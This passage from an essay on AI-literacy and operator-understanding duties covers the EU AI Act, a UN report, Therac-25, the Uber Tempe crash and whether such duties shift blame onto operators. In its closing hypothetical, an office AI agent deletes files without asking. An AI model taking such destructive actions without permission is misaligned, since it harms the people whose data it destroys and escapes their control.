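| UN experts' report (2023) | Operators | Training and instructions for the weapon | "Appropriate" | Left to each country |

Every rule either describes the required level of understanding with a word such as "appropriate", "necessary" or "properly", or sets no level at all. This is reasonable because the same rule may have to cover a simple sorting program and a system that helps to decide who gets a loan, and no single exam would suit both. Lawmakers also can't foresee what people will need to know about the next generation of systems.

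But none of the rules sets out how to test whether a particular person understands enough. An organisation could point to a training certificate, but that shows only that someone attended a course, not that they would recognise a bad plan. In the writing-assistant experiment, people who had learned more about the system were no better at catching its mistakes. When legislators revised Article 4 of the Act, they removed the requirement for a sufficient level of AI literacy instead of making the duty more measurable.

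### Do these duties shift the blame to operators?

A rule that requires an operator to understand a machine can also be used to blame her after an accident. The manufacturer can point to the manual, her employer can produce her training record, and she has to explain why she didn't act on what she had supposedly learned. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

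The Therac-25 shows how unfair that could be. No amount of training would have enabled its operators to tell that they were about to give an overdose. Saxon's list creates a similar problem for generals, who are probably too busy to assess everything on it.

The Uber crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she was not blamed merely for failing to understand the software. But the braking delay and the software's poor handling of pedestrians were Uber's doing.

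Defenders of these duties reply that the purpose is to prevent accidents, not just to assign blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the tracing condition ensures that somebody is able and motivated to step in before harm occurs. On their view, a company can't satisfy it by naming an operator as responsible. It has to find out whether people in that job can in practice do what it expects of them, and change the training or the machine if they can't. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' principle leads to the same conclusion, since an operator who can't prevent an outcome should bear little responsibility for it.

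Some of the rules follow this reasoning. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and the British policy requires designers to make understanding possible. The American draft bill is more ambiguous. It would require designs that enable operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", but after a failure, a contractor might quote those words to argue that the operator was responsible.

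The reply is convincing only if investigators ask what the operator could have known. To do this, they can use Moses and Shamo's comparison with a perfect reasoner. If even a perfect reasoner could not have told from the training and the display that something was wrong, whoever designed them is at fault. Otherwise, investigators still have to ask whether a real person could have told in the time available. By this standard, the Therac-25's operators were blameless. An office manager who had read a one-line warning that her agent deletes files without asking, and who let it work on the only copy, would have much less of an excuse.
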